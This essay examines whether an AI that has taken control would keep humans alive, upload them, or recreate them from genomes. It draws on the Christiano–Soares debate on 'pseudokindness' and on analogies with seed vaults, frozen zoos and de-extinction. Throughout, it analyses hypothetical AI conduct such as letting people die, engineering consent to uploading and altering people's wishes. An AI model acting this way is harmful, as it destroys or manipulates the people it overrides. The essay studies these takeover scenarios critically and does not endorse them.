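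For an AI deciding what to do with us, uncertainty could be enough. Suppose it gives a probability *p* to the view that uploading kills people. An upload then satisfies its preference only to a degree of 1 − *p*. If sheltering people takes 17 trillionths of its resources and uploading them takes one trillionth, it will keep their bodies alive when

*W* × *p* > 16 trillionths.

If *p* were 0.54, as in the philosophers' vote, any *W* above about 30 trillionths would be enough. Keeping people on an intact Earth, which would take a billionth of the available resources, would need a *W* of about two billionths. If uploading took as many resources as sheltering, which Greenblatt thinks possible, even a slight doubt about uploading would be enough reason to keep people in their bodies.

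An AI might not have such doubts. As Nesov notes, AIs can very easily split into any number of copies and merge what the copies learn. A mind that had always lived like this might think that a person is a pattern of information and find our attachment to our bodies odd. Soares would disagree with that AI, since in his comments he counted it as death if an AI consumes people's bodies, even if some exotic form of afterlife is possible. An AI that cared about us as individuals might ask each of us what we think about uploading, but only if it also cared about our answers.

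There are also many intermediate cases. Parfit imagined a range of operations in which a surgeon replaces more and more of his cells, so that the result resembles him less and less. At the far end, nothing of him remains, and the result is a replica of Greta Garbo at 30. He did not think there was a precise point at which he would cease to exist. In the middle of the range, he thought, we could know everything that had happened, and there would still be no further answer to whether the resulting person was him.

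Readers of Nesov's essay disagreed about a real case of this kind, cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can restore them. Nesov argued that a superintelligence could work out what a mind was like from the positions of molecules in the frozen brain, even if the brain could never work again. One reader replied that the result might behave much like him but would be more like a twin brother who had split off unusually late in life. He wanted his own first-person experience to continue and saw little reason to expect that from an approximate copy.

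### Rebuilding humanity from records

Nesov thinks the least demanding way for an AI to preserve everyone might be to digitise them, then run them as uploads or build them new bodies when it was more convenient. But he adds that a "sufficiently stingy" superintelligence could instead let everybody die and restart humanity later from genetic data. The first new children would grow up in a society of AIs pretending to be humans, and internet archives would supply our culture. He admits this sketch is clumsy, and expects a superintelligence to simulate some smoother version of the process. He writes that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity."

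Records like these take up almost no room. A human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. Storing one paused upload would take at least 23 kg of 30-terabyte drives, while storing a genome would take less than 20 milligrams of the same drives. The AI would not need everyone's genome, and the archives already exist, so recreations, like simulated humans, would hardly delay it.

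New people are a harder case than simulated humans, because they could be completely real. They could have bodies, childhoods and a home planet, grow old, and speak languages they had learned from our recordings. Even an AI whose concept of flourishing was detailed enough to exclude every kind of digital person would have no objection to them. If an AI learned from our writing that humans need bodies, as some people hope, that would not protect anyone now alive.

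Grau begins his paper with a smaller version of the same plan. The wealthy owners of a dog named Missy paid for a $2.3 million research project to clone her, so that after her death they could go on loving what they had loved in her. They accepted that the clone would not be Missy. Grau imagines Missy objecting that if they could transfer their love so easily, they had loved her shiny coat and playful character but not her. Identical twins share a genome but are different people, so eight billion people grown from our genomes would at most be our twins, born later.

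Archives would make recreations somewhat more like the originals for people who had left a lot of writing behind. An AI that took Parfit's range of cases seriously might think that a person with your genome, raised on your diaries and photographs, was slightly you. But this would not make much difference to its decision. If recreations satisfied its preference to a degree of 0.1, the value of *W* above which it would shelter us would rise from 17 trillionths to about 19 trillionths.

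A greater danger is that an AI might care about humanity as a whole, rather than about particular people. Grau observes that "one person's type is another's token", meaning that someone can treat a whole set as a single irreplaceable object. Nesov similarly defines the future of humanity as everything that develops out of our present civilisation, which may eventually include few biological humans or none. An AI could be devoted to humanity in this sense, and refuse to exchange it for any other civilisation, without minding much which humans belonged to it. It would still have to decide whether a population restarted from our records after a gap was the same humanity or a new one that resembled it. If it decided it was the same, it could let every living person die and believe that it had saved humanity.

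## Caring about what people want

Hardly anyone would agree to die so that an AI could restart humanity later from records. That objection matters to an AI that wants existing people to get what they want, but not to one that only wants flourishing humans to exist.

These preferences can also diverge in the other direction. One participant in the debate about AI kindness loathed factory farming and would have spent a large share of their resources to end it, but would not have minded a future with no chickens. An AI that felt the same way about us would help the people now alive and then let humanity die out, unless those people wanted the species to continue.

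Suppose *wᵢ(x)* is how far an arrangement *x* gives person *i* what they want, from 0 to 1. An AI that cared about the wishes of the *n* people alive when it took over might be satisfied to the degree

*v(x)* = [*w₁(x)* + *w₂(x)* + … + *wₙ(x)*] ÷ *n*.

Simulated humans are not on this list, so their lives add nothing to the total unless real people want them to exist. Killing everyone to make room for simulated humans would score close to zero, however happy the simulated humans were. Uploading everyone would score 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of people for whom uploading would defeat everything they want. The AI would score higher by uploading only volunteers. An AI that cared about particular people, rather than about what they want, would have more scope to upload them, because it could decide for itself that a scan preserves a person.

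### Cows and cow-shaped objects

In 2023 Christiano argued that humans care a little about what others want, and that AIs might too. He said that we care slightly whether actual cows get what they actually want. If we only liked having cows around, some highly optimised cow-shaped objects might satisfy us better. He said we try to understand cows' preferences and to avoid doing things they would think perverse if they understood what we were doing.

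Christiano called this "kindness". Soares thought the word had too many other associations and suggested "pseudokindness", which means using some resources to satisfy the preferences of weak agents that already exist.

Christiano's answer to the objection that humans kill cows was that we do it when it helps us appreciably with something else, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thought it safe to say that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. The amount is believable, because a millionth is only about $100 million a year by his estimate elsewhere that a trillionth is about $100 a year.

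Critics replied that we spend far more on meat, milk and eggs than on animals' interests, and that people have often shown no kindness to animals or to people outside their group. This objection is serious if an AI has much to gain by harming us, but weaker if sparing us requires it to give up as little as Christiano thinks.

He also thought that people who are kind in this sense correct their mistakes. If ordinary people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the help, they would try something else. He could imagine some utilitarians continuing with help that its recipients considered as bad as murder, but he thought most people would ask the recipients, learn that they did not want to die, and not kill them.

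### From one kind species to AIs

Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky put about a 90% chance on an AI giving less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. Humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, give more than a millionth. He found it odd to be so confident that AIs would be at least a million times less kind than humans are.

He expected kindness to be more likely in a mind with many messy, loosely related preferences, since each preference adds a chance that a trillionth of the total will be kind. Kindness on that scale also uses so few resources that training would hardly select against it.

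One objection is that every species has quirks and might wrongly expect other minds to share them, and that we ask whether an AI would be kind only because kindness is one of ours. Christiano agreed that it would be a mistake to expect other minds to share our interest in art. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so we would have reason to ask even if kindness were not one of our quirks.

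Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents of history that made humans kind, including our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano thought a long list counted against kindness being rare. If many separate factors each add a little, other minds will probably have some factors of their own. AIs, for example, learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating users well.

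Christiano found one argument for a difference between humans and AIs compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. If kindness was a real handicap in enough of that training, the AI would eventually lose it. He could see the chance of a kind AI falling to 50% or somewhat lower, but thought a figure near zero was absurd.

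His argument makes near-certainty hard to defend, but it does not establish a probability on its own. It also assumes that humans are an example of pseudokindness, which Soares denied.

### Soares's replies

Soares accepted that we would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would do so in that way.

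Soares began by saying that satisfying a preference can mean many things. An AI might go by what people say they want, by what their behaviour suggests, or by what they would want after long reflection. A smoker, for example, says he wants to quit, buys another packet, and might on reflection want something else. Soares thought a superintelligence could work out which interpretation we would choose, but he doubted that its preference would happen to refer to that one, since there are so many others.

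He next worried that people would have power without the wisdom to use it. If the AI simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, he noted, and some would commit themselves to one forever if they could. The online resources to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly describe a small habitable world where the AI satisfies people's loving wishes but also their spiteful and vengeful ones, before they have had time to outgrow them.

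Christiano's self-correcting helper does not handle this very well, because nobody complains. Soares was thinking mainly of creatures whose preferences are not very consistent, rather than creatures who hate the help. The inconsistent ones agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

Finally, he doubted that humans are pseudokind. He might give all the fish in the world what they want for $5, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings who understood friendship. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires or leaving it alone. An agent will not use even a millionth of its resources for something if it prefers a slightly different use of them.

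This applies the value version of the cheap-substitute argument to wishes. The fish survive in a sense, but as the fish Soares would like them to be. He said someone might propose making two copies of the alien civilisation and treating each differently, but he was sceptical of that too.

The fish example is better evidence about Soares than about people in general. Many people would leave a wild animal alone even if they could improve its character. Fish also cannot tell us whether they want to be changed. Christiano asked instead about a weaker, very alien species that could talk to us clearly and had preferences about as consistent as ours. If its members told us that our improvements were as bad as death, it is hard to believe that most of us would go ahead.

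### What people would want if they knew more

Soares thought an AI would have trouble doing right by us unless it followed our extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wish we were. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not get him what he wants.

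*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a version for all of humanity. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew and could think as fast, to the extent that most of them would agree. For instance, nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things.

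Fred's diamond is an easy case because he would agree at once if he saw inside the boxes. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated volition to them as they are now. He thought humans should not act on a friend's behalf unless the friend would readily agree, because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should not override him.

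He was stricter about genies. He thought a genie that warned Fred his wish would kill him, and then granted it because Fred insisted, would be little better than a murderer.

Christiano did not think an AI had to act on people's extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone. In practice, respecting someone's preferences usually involves leaving them some autonomy and paying attention to what they want now. Another participant asked why an AI that was afraid of ruining us would not simply withhold new power and wisdom. Somebody else observed that you could measure a fish's interests by its pleasure, how natural its surroundings are, or how little anyone interferes with it, and still find an action that is better than killing the fish on all three measures.

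That is a strong argument against death, since the wish to stay alive is among the simplest and most common people have. It is a weaker argument that our other interests would be protected. An AI unsure how to measure our interests might choose something reasonable on every measure, but an AI that had settled on one measure would choose whatever scored highest on it, even if the result was terrible on the others.

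Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal included a safeguard that would help here. The AI would need much less agreement and certainty to hold back from an action than to take one. Our distant future selves could say "stop" fairly easily, but the AI would need far better evidence before it imposed a change we could not yet understand. An AI with this caution would probably leave us much as we are. But Yudkowsky was describing what programmers should try to build, and a preference that training produced by accident might not include this caution.

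### Where the two men ended up

Soares changed his view more than Christiano did. He first guessed that there were so many ways of caring about weak agents that people would end up dead, though he was not sure he would go above 90%. By the end he leaned somewhat more towards an AI that kept existing humans around and warped them in some direction it preferred. He said that concern for existing agents might be a common result of fairly random drives, and that this plausibly supported such an outcome at a level of at least 1 in 1,000. He did not know where he would settle.

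It is not obvious that we should want an AI to care about us slightly. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of enjoyment in exercising arbitrary power over others, and thought he might prefer a quick death to the combined result of its whims. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about us in ways we would hate. He disputed only the claim that it would probably not care about us at all.

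Soares also came to think that saying everyone would die might mislead people if it left out that an AI could store their brain states and run them later. He had been counting such outcomes as death because most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. Christiano replied that the distinction between death and storage was important for an AI that would give a trillionth of its resources to kindness. If the AI would give a billionth, he did not think people's bodies would have to die.

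Christiano's position hardly changed. He said he disagreed, but was happy that Soares had laid out his view. Soares thought the real disagreement might be about whether doing right by others "in an intuitively reasonable way" is a simple and natural thing for a mind to want. He could believe that wanting to grant wishes within a budget is simple and natural, but thought this was much less likely for the subtler kind of help Christiano had in mind.

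In 2025 Soares was still sceptical. Replying to Greenblatt's notes, he wrote that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy any weak preference about humans. But he and Yudkowsky also accept that an AI would not need to be given a complete list of human values, because in principle its goal could refer to humanity and whatever humans are trying to do. This makes Christiano's hope less far-fetched, though they think current training methods are far too crude to instil such a goal reliably.

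### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith gives a different account of human kindness, in which a nice agent responds directly to what others want. If aliens don't want you to kill them, that is itself a reason not to, although other reasons can outweigh it. Preferring better things than paperclips is not enough to make an agent nice. He notes that a utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible would, in theory, have the same reason to kill us as an AI that wanted paperclips, because our bodies are not the most efficient use of the atoms.

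Carlsmith connects this with the boundaries that liberal societies draw around people's bodies, homes and property. He imagines law-abiding humans who make paperclips as a hobby and fill their garages with them. Most of us would think this a waste, but we would not break in and use the metal for something better. He calls a preference about what other people do within their own space a "meddling" preference. Soares's wish to teach the fish about friendship is an example.

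An AI that respected boundaries would not need to know which interpretation of our wishes was best, because it could leave us to argue about that ourselves. Carlsmith thinks niceness includes both respecting boundaries and helping others on their own terms when that takes little effort. His account answers Soares better than wish-granting does, because much of the harm Soares describes begins when the AI does too much.

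But somebody has to say where the boundaries are. Our bodies are clearly ours, but the AI could kill us without touching them by taking the sunlight or heating the oceans, so a boundary that protected us would also have to include a place to live. Carlsmith admits that questions about ownership are hard, and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

Liberal societies also cross boundaries to stop serious harm, such as when parents torture a child. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality required them to build a superintelligence that would turn everyone, including children, into paperclips. The commenter expected a significant faction of humans to demand that we intervene by force. An AI might feel similarly about something we do.

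Carlsmith is asking what human niceness is and how people should treat AIs with different values. He does not claim that AIs will be nice. He also doesn't think boundaries are enough for a good future. If the paperclip lovers peacefully became the most powerful group, they could leave everybody else a large, secure backyard and turn nearly all the other galaxies into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

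### A baby

Soares asked what a pseudokind AI would do with a baby. A baby wants milk, warmth and company. The AI could prevent it from growing up and provide these forever, and the baby would never ask for anything else.

Extrapolating what a baby would want is not much help, because a baby could become many different adults who would want different things. Yudkowsky's rule of stopping where a friend would readily agree does not work either, as he recognised when he named parents and children as an exception. Adults are protected from replacement by stand-ins because they object to it, but a baby has no opinion about it and is protected only if someone objects on its behalf.

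Parents usually want their baby to live and grow up, so an AI that took adults' wishes seriously would let them raise the baby. This fits Christiano's view that common sense can resolve much of the question, and it requires no theory of the baby's true preferences.

Caring about what people want gives less protection over several generations. Almost everyone alive a century from now will have grown up under the AI's rule, so any influence it has on how children grow up will also affect what later adults want. Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI that lets humanity change but biases the direction of that change, which it could do without overruling any adult.

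### Saying yes under pressure

Suppose an AI offers a woman a choice between a bare underground shelter and a pleasant life as an upload. She believes that uploading is death, but the shelter is cramped and her friends have already gone, so she eventually agrees. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, would not count this as a death, since she consented. A commenter objected that if an AI had manoeuvred people into choosing between death, a basic life and a vastly richer digital life, most would choose the digital life, but their consent would be very ambiguous.

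Whether the AI is to blame for the pressure to upload depends partly on how much it cares. An AI that would give only a trillionth of its resources to our wishes would not spend 17 trillionths on sheltering people, though a trillionth might be just enough to upload them. Its offer would be grim but honest, like a surgeon's offer to amputate a leg when nothing else will save the patient. An AI that would give a billionth could provide the shelters nearly 60 times over. If it still made the shelters miserable so that people would choose uploading, it would be engineering their consent to save resources.

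An AI that treated agreement as a formality would have good reason to do this. One that cared about what the woman wanted would also consider what she would have chosen if the shelter had been decent, and whether she would feel tricked once she understood how the AI had arranged her options. So it matters whether the AI's preference is about consent itself or the wishes that consent is supposed to express. The AI would have less reason to arrange her options this way if uploading and sheltering people took about the same resources, as Greenblatt thinks they might.

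### Wishes that are easy to meet

An AI could also keep everybody alive, in their own bodies, and change what they want. If people wanted nothing but to sit in a warm room, it could satisfy them completely with very few resources. This would count as success if the only criterion were whether existing people got what they wanted.

Suppose *F(P, t)* is how well the world at time *t* satisfies a set of wishes *P*. An AI might try to maximise the total over time of

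*F(Pₜ, t)*,

where *Pₜ* is whatever people want at that time. It would then have a reason to alter their wishes. Or it might maximise the total of

*F(P₀, t)*,

where *P₀* is what people wanted when it took over. It would then have no reason to alter them, but it might hold humanity to its present wishes for ever, including the cruel and foolish ones. A weak AI with either goal could look just like a kind one, because it could not yet do much to change people or to stop them changing.

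Saving resources is not the AI's only reason to alter people. People's wishes conflict, so no arrangement can satisfy all of them. Two people may want to marry the same person, or each may want the other's religion to disappear. If an unaltered population could never get above 0.8 on the AI's scale and an altered one could reach 1, the AI would prefer the altered one even if both took the same resources. Neither caring about particular people nor caring about their wishes reliably rules out this cheap substitute, because all the original people are still there and say they are content.

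A kind person would not count getting rid of someone's wish as fulfilling it. If a nurse sedates a patient who keeps asking to go home, the requests stop, but he has not got what he wanted. People also have wishes about their own wishes. Most of us want to be able to learn things and change our minds, but don't want anyone to change our desires without asking. An AI that counted these wishes in *P₀* would have a reason not to alter us secretly and not to stop us from changing.

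An AI that cared about what people want could still change us a great deal through small steps, each of which we accepted. Describing the end result at the start and asking people whether they would agree to it could guard against this, but it would also rule out some good changes. For example, a six-year-old might be appalled to hear that she will one day lose interest in her toys and want to spend the evening talking.

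## Seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding

People have great power over other species, and most people care about them at least slightly. Conservation is the best-documented case of a powerful species with a weak concern for others. If the cheap-substitute argument is usually right about weak concern, people should keep animals and plants in freezers and cages wherever that costs less than protecting their habitat. They sometimes do, but captivity is not always cheaper, and people often pay to protect species in the wild even when captivity would cost less.

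### What people keep, and what it costs

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. Genebanks, which keep seeds for plant breeders and researchers, send duplicates there in case they lose the originals. The collection passed 1.4 million samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reported that another 21 genebanks sent more than 16,000 samples in October, including the first from Ukraine in four years.

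The vault is cheap. The *FAQ* from NordGen, the Nordic countries' genebank, which manages the deposits, gives about €8.3 million for construction, €20 million for a later upgrade and €1 million a year for running costs. The vault held just under a million samples at the time, so running it cost about €1 a year for each sample of about 500 seeds.

Storing seeds is cheap, but other people do the expensive work before the seeds arrive. At a large genebank in Mexico, *Costing the conservation of genetic resources* put the cost of keeping a healthy sample for another year at $0.19 for wheat and $0.93 for maize. For plants that feed livestock, *Progress and Challenges in Ex Situ Conservation of Forage Germplasm* gives full costs of $125 to $315 per sample, including collecting, testing, regrowing and administration. Seeds eventually die even in the cold, so samples have to be regrown, which accounts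 for about 45% of European genebanks' costs, according to *Optimizing the accession-level quantity of seeds to put into storage*.

Svalbard is weak evidence of concern for other species, because it exists to protect plants that are useful to us. The Millennium Seed Bank in England is a better example, because it stores wild plants. The botanist Heywood, who helped organise the world's botanic gardens for conservation, reported in 2009 that the bank planned to save a tenth of all seed-bearing plant species for about £80 million. If there are 300,000 such species, that is about £2,700 per species saved.

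The Frozen Zoo in San Diego does something similar for animals. According to the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, it keeps living cells from over 11,500 animals of 1,337 species in liquid nitrogen. That is almost twice as many animals as live in the Alliance's two parks. The Alliance also reports that scientists have used skin cells from the collection to clone a black-footed ferret and two Przewalski's horses. In August 2026 it announced that it would link the samples to a worldwide database of animals' health and care records (San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, 2026).

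Freezing a large animal's cells is much easier than turning them into a living animal. Only two northern white rhinos are left, a mother and daughter, Najin and Fatu, and guards in Kenya watch over them day and night. By April 2026, BioRescue had made 39 embryos and carried out six transfers into southern white rhinos, but none had led to a lasting pregnancy, according to Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026). The German government has supported the work with up to about €6 million over six years, according to Leibniz-IZW's *World's first successful embryo transfer in rhinos*.

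### When captivity costs more

In 2009 the plant scientists Li and Pritchard estimated that storing seeds as insurance against extinction can cost as little as 1% of what it costs to protect plants in the wild. The cheap-substitute argument relies on savings of this size. But a reserve protects many species at once, and adding one more rare plant to an existing reserve costs little. Storage also doesn't work for every plant. Drying and freezing would kill the seeds of 36% of critically endangered plants, according to Mongabay's *More than one third of critically endangered plants cannot be conserved* (2018). Cocoa, coffee and mango seeds have the same problem.

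Large mammals can cost more to conserve in captivity than in the wild. In 1995, the conservation scientist Andrew Balmford and his colleagues compared zoos with well-protected reserves. Across nine groups of large mammals, populations grew about as fast in the wild as in captivity, and each animal consistently cost less to keep in the wild. Captive breeding looked more competitive for small animals.

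A frozen seed has almost stopped living, while a captive rhino still eats, and its keeper has to buy the food it would find for itself in the wild. One South African millionaire bred about 2,000 southern white rhinos on a ranch until he ran out of money. The charity African Parks bought the herd cheaply in 2023 and first had to make sure the animals had enough to eat. National Geographic's *What Does It Take to Move 2,000 Rhinos?* (2026) describes the charity's current plan to move them to new homes across Africa.

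Balmford and colleagues compared zoos' costs with reserves' budgets, which cover rangers and fences but not the crops or minerals that somebody else could have got from the land. Lost opportunities of this kind would be nearly all that an AI gave up by sparing the Earth. So even if a wild rhino costs less than a captive one, keeping people on an intact Earth might not take fewer of an AI's resources than keeping them in shelters.

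The comparison shows that keeping something alive in an artificial environment can take a lot of resources, so a shelter is not necessarily the most economical way to satisfy the AI's preference. Frozen records are more likely to be economical, for people as for plants. But an AI that wanted flourishing would also have to spend resources turning those records back into people or running them as uploads.

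### What captivity does to a species

Keepers who want to preserve a species exactly as it is still end up changing it. Animals that cope well with cages and regular meals leave more offspring in captivity, so their genes spread. The geneticist Richard Frankham warned in *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (2008) that the traits that spread this way are overwhelmingly harmful in the wild.

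Frankham and his colleagues had measured the effect in fruit flies. They kept 23 populations in comfortable laboratory conditions for 50 generations, then moved them to harsher conditions that stood in for the wild. Every population reproduced 64% to 86% less successfully there than the control flies did. The smallest populations suffered badly from inbreeding. The largest did badly too, because natural selection, which works more efficiently in large populations, had adapted them to the laboratory.

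Fish can change much faster. Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2007) studied steelhead, a kind of trout that migrates to sea, in Oregon's Hood River. They estimated that each generation of hatchery breeding reduced the fish's reproductive success in the wild by about 40%. If the losses continued at that rate, three generations would leave the fish with 0.6³, or about 22%, of their original success.

Nobody chose these changes. In the value version of the cheap-substitute argument, an AI edits people because it prefers the edited version, much as people might remove parasites from nature. But animals in hatcheries can change even when their keepers have no such preference. Humanity in a shelter might likewise adapt to it over many generations, unless the AI noticed the change and thought it worth preventing.

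Whether a changed animal still counts depends on the description the keeper uses. In 2001 a federal judge in Oregon struck down the legal protection of coastal coho salmon because the government had classed hatchery and wild fish as one population but protected only the wild ones. The fisheries agency responded with a policy of counting hatchery fish mainly for what they contribute to self-sustaining wild populations. It had to be this specific because salmon kept in a tank met the simpler description.

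Freezing prevents most genetic change, since a frozen embryo doesn't breed, but it doesn't preserve what animals learn from each other. The rhino researchers could store their embryos for a very long time, but they are in a hurry because they want a calf to spend years with Najin and Fatu and learn how its kind behaves. If both females die first, southern white rhinos will have to raise the calf. If an AI restarted humanity from genomes, this problem would be more serious, because the first children would have no humans to raise them.

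Living collections can also fail altogether. In 2023 Donal Smith and colleagues traced the fate since 1950 of species that survived only in captivity or cultivation. People had returned 12 to the wild, and 11 had gone extinct. More than 70 others still survived only in human care, and most of the animal species among them had populations too small to be secure. These species were already close to extinction when people took them in, so the record would probably be better if rescuers had started earlier. Abeli concludes in *Ex situ collections and their potential for the restoration of extinct plants* that recovering a plant's lost genetic diversity from stored material alone is "highly challenging".

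### Grey wolves with twenty edits

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists read DNA from an ancient tooth and skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and used cloning to produce three pups, which dogs carried to term. Colossal said the two species share about 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has roughly 2.4 billion letters, so the two species would differ at about 12 million of them, compared with the 20 places Colossal edited.

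The edits concentrated on visible traits, such as size, build and a pale coat. Nguyen and colleagues' search for a baseball similarly produced the red stitching without the ball. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, defended the name by defining species by appearance, so that an animal that looks like a dire wolf is one. She also told *New Scientist* that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits.

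The canid specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses species' extinction risk, concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor acceptable proxies for them. Under IUCN guidelines, a proxy should be able to fill the extinct animal's role in an ecosystem, and nobody had shown that these animals could. The group added that making look-alikes does not change the status of an extinct species and might harm living species.

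Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, was more enthusiastic. His department enforces much of the law that protects endangered species. In a post on the day of the announcement, he welcomed de-extinction as a possible basis for conservation and hoped the endangered species list would become unnecessary. Soon afterwards he reportedly told staff who were worried about losing a species to pick their favourite and "call up Colossal".

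This is close to the cheap-substitute argument. Once a substitute seemed available, Burgum, an official responsible for the originals, suggested that they might need less protection. But his department also leases public land for drilling and mining, so he had other reasons to want fewer restrictions. That same month, federal agencies proposed to rescind a rule under which destroying an endangered animal's habitat can count as harming the animal. They based their case on the wording of the law, not on de-extinction.

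*Breaking news* (WJG, 2026), a column in the Philippine newspaper *Daily Tribune*, describes artificial eggs that might help bring back the giant moa, an extinct New Zealand bird. Colossal has also joined the effort to save the northern white rhino, according to Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *Colossal Biosciences joins BioRescue on its mission*. The same techniques can help people save an endangered animal or give them an excuse to let it die out.

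Most people do not seem to want assisted reproduction to replace habitat protection. In a survey of the Czech Republic, Germany and Italy that BioRescue published in February 2026, respondents broadly supported assisted reproduction for wildlife when it was used alongside habitat protection and zoos. This is encouraging, but respondents did not have to pay for the habitat.

### Why a perfect copy might be worth less

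In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot argued that a perfect copy of something natural can still be worth less than the original. His argument would apply even if Colossal eventually made an animal with every gene of a dire wolf. Elliot was answering people who thought that mining wild dunes did no lasting harm if the company restored them afterwards. He compared the restored dunes to a forged painting. We value wild land partly because people did not make it, much as we value a Vermeer partly because Vermeer painted it.

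He also imagined owning a beautiful carved object and then learning that somebody had been killed so that the carver could use the bone. The object looks the same, but he no longer values it. This example fits the cheap-substitute argument well because an AI that shared Elliot's outlook would object to even a delightful simulated humanity if making room for it had required killing everyone else.

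Elliot valued the original for where it came from, which differs slightly from Cohen's bias towards valuable things that already exist. He did not think origin was all that mattered, and he accepted that restored land was better than ruined land. But even a slight concern with origins, like Cohen's bias, would break a tie in favour of real humans over invented ones.

People vary a lot in how much they care about this. Przewalski's horses died out in the wild in the 1960s, and the wild herds now in Mongolia descend from zoo animals. Few visitors seem to think of them as fakes. Elliot could reply that the horses come from an unbroken line of ancestors, which a simulated human would not. But uploads are also connected to the original, and an AI might think of them as restored paintings, not forgeries. Elliot's argument is also about what we have reason to value, so it gives no grounds to expect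 that training would make an AI value origins.

### Paying for animals that nobody will see

Many people who will never see a blue whale would still be sorry if the last one died. Economists use the term "existence value" for the worth people place on a thing's mere existence. The idea goes back to John Krutilla's *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). Existence value has no market price, so researchers usually estimate it by asking people how much they would pay to protect something.

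The amount people say they would pay often depends little on how much the money would protect. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked groups of people in 1993 what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning, and told each group a different number of deaths that the covers would prevent.

| Birds saved | Average amount people would pay | Amount per bird |
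|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People were willing to pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. One explanation is that they picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Another is that they are paying for the satisfaction of having helped.

The survey may exaggerate the effect. It also told people that the deaths were much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the bird population, so respondents could reasonably have thought that all three problems were small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys and found that in most of them, people's answers did depend to some extent on the quantity. Still, in many of these surveys the amount people would pay rises much more slowly than the number of animals.

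An AI with this attitude to us would be dangerous even if it insisted on real, embodied people. Suppose it valued keeping 80 million people 10/11 as much as keeping all eight billion, in line with the $80 and the $88, and that sheltering everyone would delay it by a month and lose it 17 trillionths of its resources, while sheltering 80 million would take two days and lose it one trillionth. It would save everyone only if *W*/11, the extra value it placed on keeping the rest of us, exceeded the extra loss of 16 trillionths, so *W* would have to be more than 176 trillionths. If *W* were between 1.1 and 176 trillionths, it would keep 80 million of us and let the other 99% die.

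The concept of existence value also doesn't specify what has to exist. If Najin and Fatu died tomorrow, there would be no living northern white rhinos, but frozen embryos would remain. Someone who wanted the subspecies to exist might be heartbroken, or might see the loss as temporary. The surveys are about living animals, so they don't indicate whether an AI would count a humanity it had stored as still existing.

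### How far the comparison holds

The biggest problem for the analogy is that people usually treat stores as backups. When war cut ICARDA, an international centre for dryland farming, off from its genebank in Syria, it had duplicates in the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, but nobody suggested that these removed the need for farmers in the region to grow crops. In 2015, 2017 and 2019, ICARDA withdrew about 116,500 samples, nearly all that have ever been taken out of the vault, and grew new seed from them. It has since been returning seed to the vault, including 2,707 samples in June 2025, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*.

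The Convention on Biological Diversity also directs governments to use seed banks, zoos and similar methods mainly to complement protection in the wild. Heywood noted that the main fund supporting the convention would not pay for such collections. Protected areas now cover about a sixth of the world's land, far more than zoos and freezers would need. This would be hard to explain if weak concern always led people to choose the cheapest way to prevent extinction.

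Conservationists have long worried about substitution. Heywood recalled that many of them strongly resisted storing the seeds of wild plants, partly because governments might decide that a species in a seed bank needed no protection in the wild. Governments have mostly not done this, at least openly. But conservationists worked hard to prevent it, and an AI that had taken over would not have to listen to people like them.

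Governments also protect wild places for reasons that have little to do with concern for animals. Forests hold water and store carbon, and tourists pay to see elephants. A superintelligence would need none of this, so if it cared about us as much as we care about wildlife, it would leave us less than we leave wildlife.

Even with those extra reasons, protection often falls short. In 2003 Balmford reported that rich countries were spending only about a third of what their land reserves needed, and that the shortfall was worse in poor countries. Leader-Williams (1990), in *Black rhinos and African elephants*, found that both animals declined faster where governments spent less on protecting them. Most people in those countries presumably did not want rhinos to disappear, but the animals' survival depended on funding for rangers.

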